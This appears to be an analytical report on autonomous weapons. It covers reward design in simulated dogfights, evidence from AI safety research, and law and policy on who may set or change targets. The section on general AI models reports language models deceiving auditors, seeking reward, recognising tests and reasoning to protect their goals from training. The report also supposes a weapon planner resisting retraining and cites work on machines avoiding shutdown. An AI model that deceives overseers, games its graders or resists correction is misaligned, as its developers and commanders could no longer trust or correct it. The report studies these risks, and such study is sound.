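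That makes overconfidence dangerous. If recognition software reported 99% confidence when it was right only 70% of the time, the drone would attack without asking. It would calculate an average value of 9.7 per attack, but the actual average would be 1. Neural networks' scores are not reliable probabilities, so this is a serious practical objection to letting the drone decide when to ask.

Too much uncertainty causes a different problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot will defer so often that it is of little use. Such a weapon would in effect need approval for every strike.

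The argument also weakens when the person and the machine have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a machine may then have an incentive to prevent a shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. A drone operator with a blurred picture might reasonably veto a strike that the drone's sensors supported. Better communication might reduce the conflict, but drones and their operators will rarely have exactly the same information.

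More fundamentally, the original argument assumes the machine already aims to do what is best for the person. It explains why such a machine would accept correction, but not how to train one. The CoinRun agent was trained with a correct reward and still learned to pursue a different goal.

### Rewards in air combat

The best public information on rewards in military AI comes from simulated dogfights. In 2019 and 2020, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, where eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16. The winning agent, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which hosted the contest.

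*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second. The simulator rewarded only damage, which a jet inflicted by keeping its opponent in a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Damage per second was (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500, so a jet did twice as much damage at 500 feet as at 1,750.

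The team added rewards for closing in from behind and penalties for being in the opponent's line of fire, getting too close in a chase or flying too low. The penalty for flying low was 4 / (1 + e^((h − 1,300)/20)), where h is the height in feet. It was almost nothing at 1,500 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and nearly 4 at 1,000 feet. A jet that flew below 1,000 feet lost the fight.

Small changes to the reward produced very different flying. One version rewarded the agent for pointing at its opponent from behind. Two others rewarded pointing at the opponent but left out the angle of approach, and the agents trained on them learned to attack from every side, including head on. Lockheed's team wanted aggressive shooters, but a team that wanted to avoid head-on passes and forgot the angle term would have got the same result.

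The final agent used a fourth policy to switch between these three. All three had learned to avoid the ground, but the team also penalised the fourth for flying low, in case it learned risky combinations. The test results don't clearly show that this helped. An agent trained without the extra penalty flew too low and lost in 3 of 300 test fights. Of two similar agents trained with the penalty, one never did this and the other also did it in 3 fights. The precaution was still reasonable, because behaviours that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination.

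Heron's agent also favoured attack. It recorded 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, which calls its strategy "hyper-aggressive". Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the agent won many of its fights with Lockheed's while the two jets were nose to nose, because it held its aim slightly better. That record is excellent in a contest, but an air force might object to losing 16 real jets, and would have to include a penalty for such losses in the reward.

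These agents had little reason to make long-term plans. Pope and colleagues set γ to 0.99, and the policies that flew the jet acted 50 times a second. A reward one second away therefore counted for 61% of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1%. A controller trained this way could still learn dangerous behavior, but it would be unlikely to learn the long-term scheming in the 2023 story.

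AI agents have since flown a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first in-air dogfights between an AI-flown and a human-flown F-16. The agents had taught themselves in "billions" of simulations that included mission rules of engagement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

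The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights. Citing a DARPA video, Breaking Defense (2024) adds that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight.

This is good evidence that trained controllers can fly safely within limits that engineers have tested thoroughly. It shows little about how the controllers would choose targets, because the opponent was always the other aircraft. The programme has also published much less about its rewards than Lockheed's team did about theirs, and the results of the dogfights are classified.

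### Evidence from general AI models

Since 2025, much of the evidence about unintended goals has come from large language models. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tests whether models deceive people or covertly pursue goals that their developers don't want. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, sometimes deceived people in tests, for example by giving auditors false measurements, but did so less often than OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Instructions stating strongly that only one goal mattered had a significant effect on this behaviour.

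That is more like the boat race than the coin game, because the goal came from the instructions and the model pursued it in unacceptable ways. A commander who told a language-model planner that nothing mattered except destroying the radars might cause a similar problem without meaning to.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a summary of the laboratory's work, reports that a training method studied with OpenAI in September 2025 significantly reduced covert misbehaviour by AI models but did not eliminate it. The result is hard to interpret because the models increasingly recognised that they were being tested. In July 2026 Apollo reported that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models increased reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever a model believes its grader will reward.

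*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, Apollo, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally considered how its actions might shape later versions of itself. For example, it reasoned that misbehaving now could make similar behaviour more likely after training. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tests did not mention training.

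They call it update-aware reasoning. They worry that a model with bad goals could use it to behave well in training and so keep those goals. In their examples, however, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has described reasoning similar to GLM-5.3's in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, but at other times it considered that possibility and went ahead anyway.

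A weapon's planner that protects its goals could be a problem even if those goals are good. If a government narrowed its list of permitted targets and retrained the planner to match, the planner might protect its earlier goals and not fully adopt the new list.

None of this shows that a weapon has learned a goal of its own. The models in these studies can reason in words about graders and training, which a small network that labels vehicles in a video can't do. The reports also describe occasional behaviour, mostly in tests, and a passage of reasoning is weaker evidence of a lasting goal than consistent behaviour. Apollo's July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it was compared with. The findings matter most for weapons that use a large language model to plan or select targets.

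### Four kinds of system

How a goal could arise depends on what the trained software does and whether it keeps learning after activation.

| System | What it learns | Could it learn a goal? | Main difficulty in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recogniser | Which label fits an image | Hardly, because it only labels | Unfamiliar objects and conditions |
| Trained controller | Which action to take | Yes, before launch | Situations the simulator left out |
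| System that learns in use | Which labels or actions to use, with changes after launch | Yes, before or after launch | The tested version may no longer exist |
| Language-model planner | How to interpret orders and make plans | Yes, and it can also take a goal too far | It may recognise the test |

A fixed recogniser that learned to detect mud instead of tanks would have made a mistake like the one in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues note the similarity but say it is more useful to call this a recognition error, because it is hard to separate such a system's abilities from its goal.

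A trained controller chooses actions, so it can learn to pursue an outcome. If engineers freeze it before launch, they can at least test the version that will fly, but its behavior may still depend on the hardware. Pope and colleagues found that the same network's outputs differed by about one part in a million between graphics processors. Over thousands of decisions, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by rounding the numbers, but the finding is a good reason to test a weapon on the hardware it will carry.

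Heron's agent was frozen in this sense. DIGIT reports that it could not learn during its five fights with the F-16 pilot, who changed tactics and survived longer each time. An air force would be tempted to let its software adapt as well. The X-62A team updates its agents between flights. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the team can use data from one flight to update the agents and fly the new versions within hours. People can test each version before it flies, although a few hours may not be enough to find a rare fault.

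Learning during a mission removes that opportunity. It also gives the weapon less reliable feedback. A simulator has a record of which objects are tanks, but a drone over a battlefield has to estimate whether its own strikes succeeded. If it counted a large fire as a successful strike, it might learn to target fuel tankers, including civilian ones, rather than tanks. Twenty drones that started out identical could also behave differently after a week of separate missions.

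Learning in use can also help. In *CoinRun*, a different kind of agent kept learning in the new levels without receiving any rewards there. It pursued the coin better than the ordinary agent, and went back for it in a situation where the ordinary agent got stuck. Similar learning might correct a bad goal in a weapon, but nobody could be sure before launch that it would make that correction rather than some other change.

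A language-model planner may behave differently from one mission to the next even when its weights are fixed, because its instructions and the information it receives change. Testers can read its plans and reasoning, which they can't do with a small controller. But OpenAI found that by the end of one round of reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about what was being rewarded had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it treated its situation as training. Trials that are recognizable as tests may therefore be a poor guide to what a planner will do on a real mission. Testers would learn more by also giving it realistic missions, with no weapons connected, and checking the plans it produces.

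## Law and policy on who may set or change targets

Governments have not agreed on a treaty specifically about autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to anyone who uses them. Some governments add their own policies. The best known is the American Directive 3000.09, which defines autonomous weapons and sets rules for approving them. In September 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on what an international instrument might contain, but its text is not binding.

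### What the American directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike.

Officials sometimes make the rule sound stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official who said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". If being in the loop means approving each strike, the statement is wrong, because the directive includes a process for approving weapons that attack without further human input. The official may have meant only that a person decides to use the weapon.

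Unless an exemption applies, a new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before the weapon enters service.

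Before development, the officials check that the design keeps attacks within the area and time the commander intends, and that its method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to anyone or anything that is not a target. Before the weapon enters service, they check operator training and the results of realistic tests. They also need evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

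An approval covers a particular use of the weapon. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings or intended target sets later change enough to fall outside what the officials approved, the weapon needs a new review. For example, a radar-hunting drone would probably not need one if another hostile radar were added to its target library, but almost certainly would if lorries were added.

The directive does not expressly forbid a weapon from changing its own targets, but it requires appropriate testing of any changes made to a system after its initial operational tests. If a drone altered its target profile during a flight, testers could not evaluate the change before it took effect. Such a drone would be hard to approve unless officials treated its learning process as part of the design they had already tested.

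The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver removes the review but not the rule on human judgement or the requirement for testing.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review if they have no autonomous mode. Autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base, ship or vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks are also exempt, as long as an operator supervises them and can step in. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. The last exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which could include jamming a drone's electronics.

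All the exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. The table applies the rules to some examples, as if the United States were developing each weapon now.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile locked onto a tank that an operator chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun on a crewed warship that shoots down missiles | No | It defends people against fast attacks by equipment |
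| Supervised gun at a base that fires automatically at people | Yes | Its targets are not equipment |
| Drone that searches an area for radars and destroys them | Yes | It attacks autonomously and isn't defending anything nearby |
| Guided bomb with an optional mode for choosing a secondary target itself | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |

The directive does not explain why these exemptions cover only equipment. One likely reason is that a missile flying towards a ship is relatively easy to recognise, has nobody on board and can't surrender, whereas a person walking towards a base might be an attacker, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. Navies have also used automatic guns against missiles for decades, so senior officials might learn little from reviewing another one.

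This reasoning is weaker for aircraft, which are equipment with people inside. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles in automatic mode would seem to fit the exemption, although Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003. Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and legal review. But senior officials outside the programme would not have to ask whether the software's criteria for identifying a missile were too broad, as they were in the case of the Tornado, one of the two jets.

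It is hard to tell how much the senior review has restrained anyone. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for any that did. Later statements were more ambiguous.

### American changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that the Pentagon must then review it every year, which gives the policy its first fixed schedule for revision. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive appears to be public.

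According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the memorandum directs the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. In a letter to the defense secretary a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect American troops and allies if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The 2003 accidents make this a reasonable concern. Shortening tests is an obvious way to save time, though the department could instead hire more testers or reduce the wait for signatures.

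Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it simply by rewriting the directive. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

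The draft also requires systems to let operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack. The directive has no such general rule for autonomous weapons. If courts or officials read the new requirement strictly, it could exclude a radar-hunting drone that has no radio link. Under a looser reading, it might allow a weapon that operators can supervise when its radio link works.

Two other proposals would help outsiders learn how these weapons perform. One would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. The other would require the Pentagon to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because accident reports seldom cover cases where an operator stopped a bad strike. But the office that would judge whether the weapons work in realistic conditions faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

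### Limits set by AI companies

Some AI companies restrict what armed forces may do with their models. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to change terms that prohibited using Claude in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight and in mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (quoted in Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). When Anthropic refused to change the terms, the government designated it a "supply chain risk".

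Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The contract reportedly bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

If that wording is accurate, the restriction depends on what the government requires. Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgement rather than human control, and it allows some weapons to select their own targets. The clause might therefore prohibit very little, and the Pentagon could alter the clause's effect by revising the directive. Anthropic's limit did not depend on government policy, but the Pentagon could respond by switching to another supplier.

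The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon also received an order to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. A respectable argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not a company's management. Varella cites five academics who agree that companies should not be the last check on unreasonable government demands, but they want stricter legal standards rather than freer use.

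Neither company's limit restricts much. US forces reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the dispute, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows a model to help people choose targets. The small recognition networks on Ukrainian and Russian drones can also be used without either company's permission.

### The United Nations drafts

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's expert group met formally for 30 days to discuss a list of "elements" for a possible instrument. The group works by consensus, so one government can block the whole text.

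The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) says that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Another measure would confine weapons to a defined perimeter and restrict their use to "military objects".

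The word "significantly" is open to interpretation. A drone that flew 100 metres outside its search area to avoid a storm would probably not have changed its mission significantly, while one that began attacking lorries as well as radars would have. Gradual changes are harder to judge. If a weapon widened its search radius by 5% on each of 20 flights, no single change would seem significant, but the final search area would be about seven times the original.

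By July 2026 the draft seems to have become stricter on this point. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty said that paragraph 36 includes assurances that only a human can change target and mission parameters.

The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated another revision on 3 September. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, the chair says the text now uses "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" are unhelpfully ambiguous. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day.

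| Date in 2025–2026 | Source | Who may change the mission |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December | Rolling text | The weapon may not change its parameters "significantly" without human intervention |
| 1 September | Human Rights Watch, on the July draft | Only a human can change target and mission parameters |
| 3 September | The chair, on the revised draft | "Material" replaces less precise words throughout the text |
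| 4 September | Turkey, shortly before adoption | The weapon may act autonomously within parameters a person has authorised |

These statements indicate the substance of the rule in paragraph 36(d) but not its exact adopted wording. They suggest that people must authorise the mission parameters and any material change to them, while the weapon can make lesser adjustments itself.

"Material" is probably better than "significantly", because lawyers usually call a fact material if it could affect a decision. A commander could ask whether a change would have made them reconsider the attack. But the commander can't judge a change while the weapon is out of radio contact, so engineers would have to decide in advance which changes were material and program the weapon not to make them.

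### Turkey's reading of paragraph 36(d)

Just before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated for the record that it understands paragraph 36(d) to let a weapon act on its own, for example to navigate or protect itself, within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It also said the text does not require constant, direct human control over every phase of a weapon's use.

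A drone that picks its own route to a target has not changed the target. Self-protection is harder to judge, because it could mean dodging a missile or destroying the launcher. Suppose a commander authorises attacks on radars, and the drone destroys a jamming vehicle that threatens its radio link. On Turkey's reading, this would be acceptable only if the commander's authorisation covered such vehicles. An authorisation to attack "anything that threatens the drone" would cover them, but it would also cover many other targets.

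Turkey's reading therefore allows anything from tight human control to very little, depending on how narrowly commanders write the parameters. It doesn't bind other governments, but it shows how a government could accept paragraph 36(d) without changing much about its weapons.

### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It adds that a weapon still counts if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that this addition was meant to address fears that the word "identify" would narrow the definition. Without the addition, a government could have argued that a radar-hunting drone was not autonomous because people had loaded its signature library.

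Before the report's adoption, the chair recorded a similar understanding of the phrase "specific group of targets". It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects to attack, the weapon is covered. The American directive makes almost the same distinction between a particular formation of tanks and a model of tank.

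The chair also said that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on its intended purpose. This makes it harder for a government to exclude a weapon from the definition by describing its autonomous mode as a backup.

At an earlier meeting, according to a United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to wording about the moment of engagement, arguing that the essential question was who determines the target, not exactly when the attack happens. The distinction is sensible because an operator who selects a tank has chosen the target even if software times the missile's final dive.

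### The dispute over "human control"

Governments argued for years about the term for the human role. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Russia objected that the term was subjective and had no general relation to international law. In March 2026 the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations rejected as too weak. Pakistan argued that the group should consider whether a safeguard would deal with modern weapons rather than whether its wording already appeared in the law.

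By September the draft referred to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to modify both nouns. In another United Nations transcript, Greece said it preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

The wording probably matters less than the measures listed under it. A government that accepted "human control" but set no limits on area or time would be promising less than one that accepted only "judgement" but set tight limits on both.

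### Restricting autonomous weapons to military equipment

The July draft no longer included the measure restricting weapons to "military objects". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats that measure as a limit to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and asks governments to restore it. The chair did not mention restoring it when presenting the revised draft on 3 September or the adopted report the following week.

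The ICRC's case is based on the possibility that a target's status will change between launch and impact. A bus carrying soldiers at launch may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in that time.

The ICRC therefore proposed a new paragraph 36(b) *bis*, which would restrict the use of these weapons to military objectives by nature. It also proposed a paragraph 35 *bis* to ban weapons whose target profile represents people or that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact. It worried that without such additions, an agreement would mostly repeat existing law. It still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch also said that a ban on targeting people could wait for those negotiations.

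The governments that resisted new rules mostly made general objections. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, Russia said that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Turkey said that the text should not create standards beyond existing law. Neither country specifically addressed the restriction to military objectives by nature, but both objections would apply to it because it goes beyond existing law.

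The ICRC's restriction could prevent a warship's automatic gun from stopping an explosive-laden speedboat, because the speedboat may be a civilian boat that has become a military objective through its use. It could also rule out autonomous attacks on civilian fuel tankers that supply an army, even though the law may allow them. But such attacks risk hitting a tanker that supplies civilians, which the ICRC wants to avoid. These examples justify a carefully written exception for defence against incoming attacks better than they justify dropping the restriction.

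Governments removed other material in the final week. The December draft said states should not make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons they could not use lawfully. The chair deleted the corresponding paragraph on 3 September, explaining that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, though it called the result a solid basis for further work.

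### The November 2026 review conference

The expert group recommended that governments endorse the elements at the CCW's review conference in November and decide there by consensus how to continue. By March, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Austria warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle anything.

Other governments did not call for a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Russia hoped for a new mandate that would keep the group as a forum for discussion. Turkey had said on 4 September that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument. Britain and China asked for a new mandate that built on the report, but neither said it should lead to a treaty.

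Because the report called for a decision by consensus, a single government could block a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Paragraph 36(d), like the other elements, creates no new legal obligations unless governments put it into a binding instrument. Without such an instrument, a government that let a weapon change its own targets would be accountable under the existing law of armed conflict, including the duty to verify targets.

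### When someone must verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives. An operator who chooses a particular tank can look at it first, but the ICRC and Aurel Sari disagree about when anyone can fulfil this duty if the weapon selects the target.

In the ICRC's view, users must assess every possible strike before they activate the weapon, and the commander must be confident by then that anything it selects will be a lawful target. When the weapon later matches an object to its target profile, the match therefore triggers an attack but does not verify that the target is lawful.

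A commander might be able to do this in a stretch of sea where the only ships are enemy warships. It would be impossible in the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, where about 10 of the weapon's 19 matches were not targets. The commander would have to choose a smaller area, use a more distinctive target profile or find another weapon. In practice, the ICRC's approach allows a machine to select a target only where it makes little legal difference which matching object it selects.

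The approach is demanding, and it would be unworkable if applied completely literally, because no commander can rule out every possible error. The ICRC more realistically asks users to consider reasonably foreseeable changes, but it does not specify how small the remaining risk of a false match has to be.

In Sari's view, nobody can finish verifying a target until a person or a weapon has found the specific object. NATO's requirement for positive identification just before a strike fits this view well.

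If the weapon does the final check, that check must be accurate enough to count as verification. A match that is right 48% of the time doesn't qualify, because attackers must treat an object as civilian when in doubt. If a better sensor cut the weapon's false-match rate from 1% to 0.01%, about 99% of its matches would be correct in the same traffic. Under Sari's argument, the weapon's accuracy where the commander uses it is therefore legally important.

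Critics can reply that machines have no legal duties, and the December draft places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Sari's argument still holds, because a person can rely on an instrument to carry out a check, as an air-defence crew relies on radar. But the person needs good reason to trust the instrument in the conditions where it is used, and the Tornado's crew died partly because the Patriot crew relied on their system without good reason.

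Sari's view could also require more human involvement than the ICRC's in some attacks. If the duty continues until the weapon has found its target, it could require an operator with a working video link and time to look to check the video, because doing so is feasible. A commander who made a careful assessment before launch could still be at fault for ignoring the video. If jamming cut the link, the weapon would have to make the check, and an attacker who relied on a poor check would have to explain why no better option was available.

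The December draft doesn't settle the disagreement because it doesn't specify when verification of an individual target must be complete. It calls for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identification, selection and engagement. The ICRC could read this as requiring a full judgement before launch, and Sari could accept it while letting the weapon make the final check.

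The ICRC and Sari would disagree less about a weapon that changes its own target profile in flight. On the ICRC's view, the commander assessed strikes under the old profile and has made no judgement about the new one. On Sari's, the weapon would be verifying targets with an untested check. On either view, the weapon should refer back to a person before it attacks anything that only the new profile would match.
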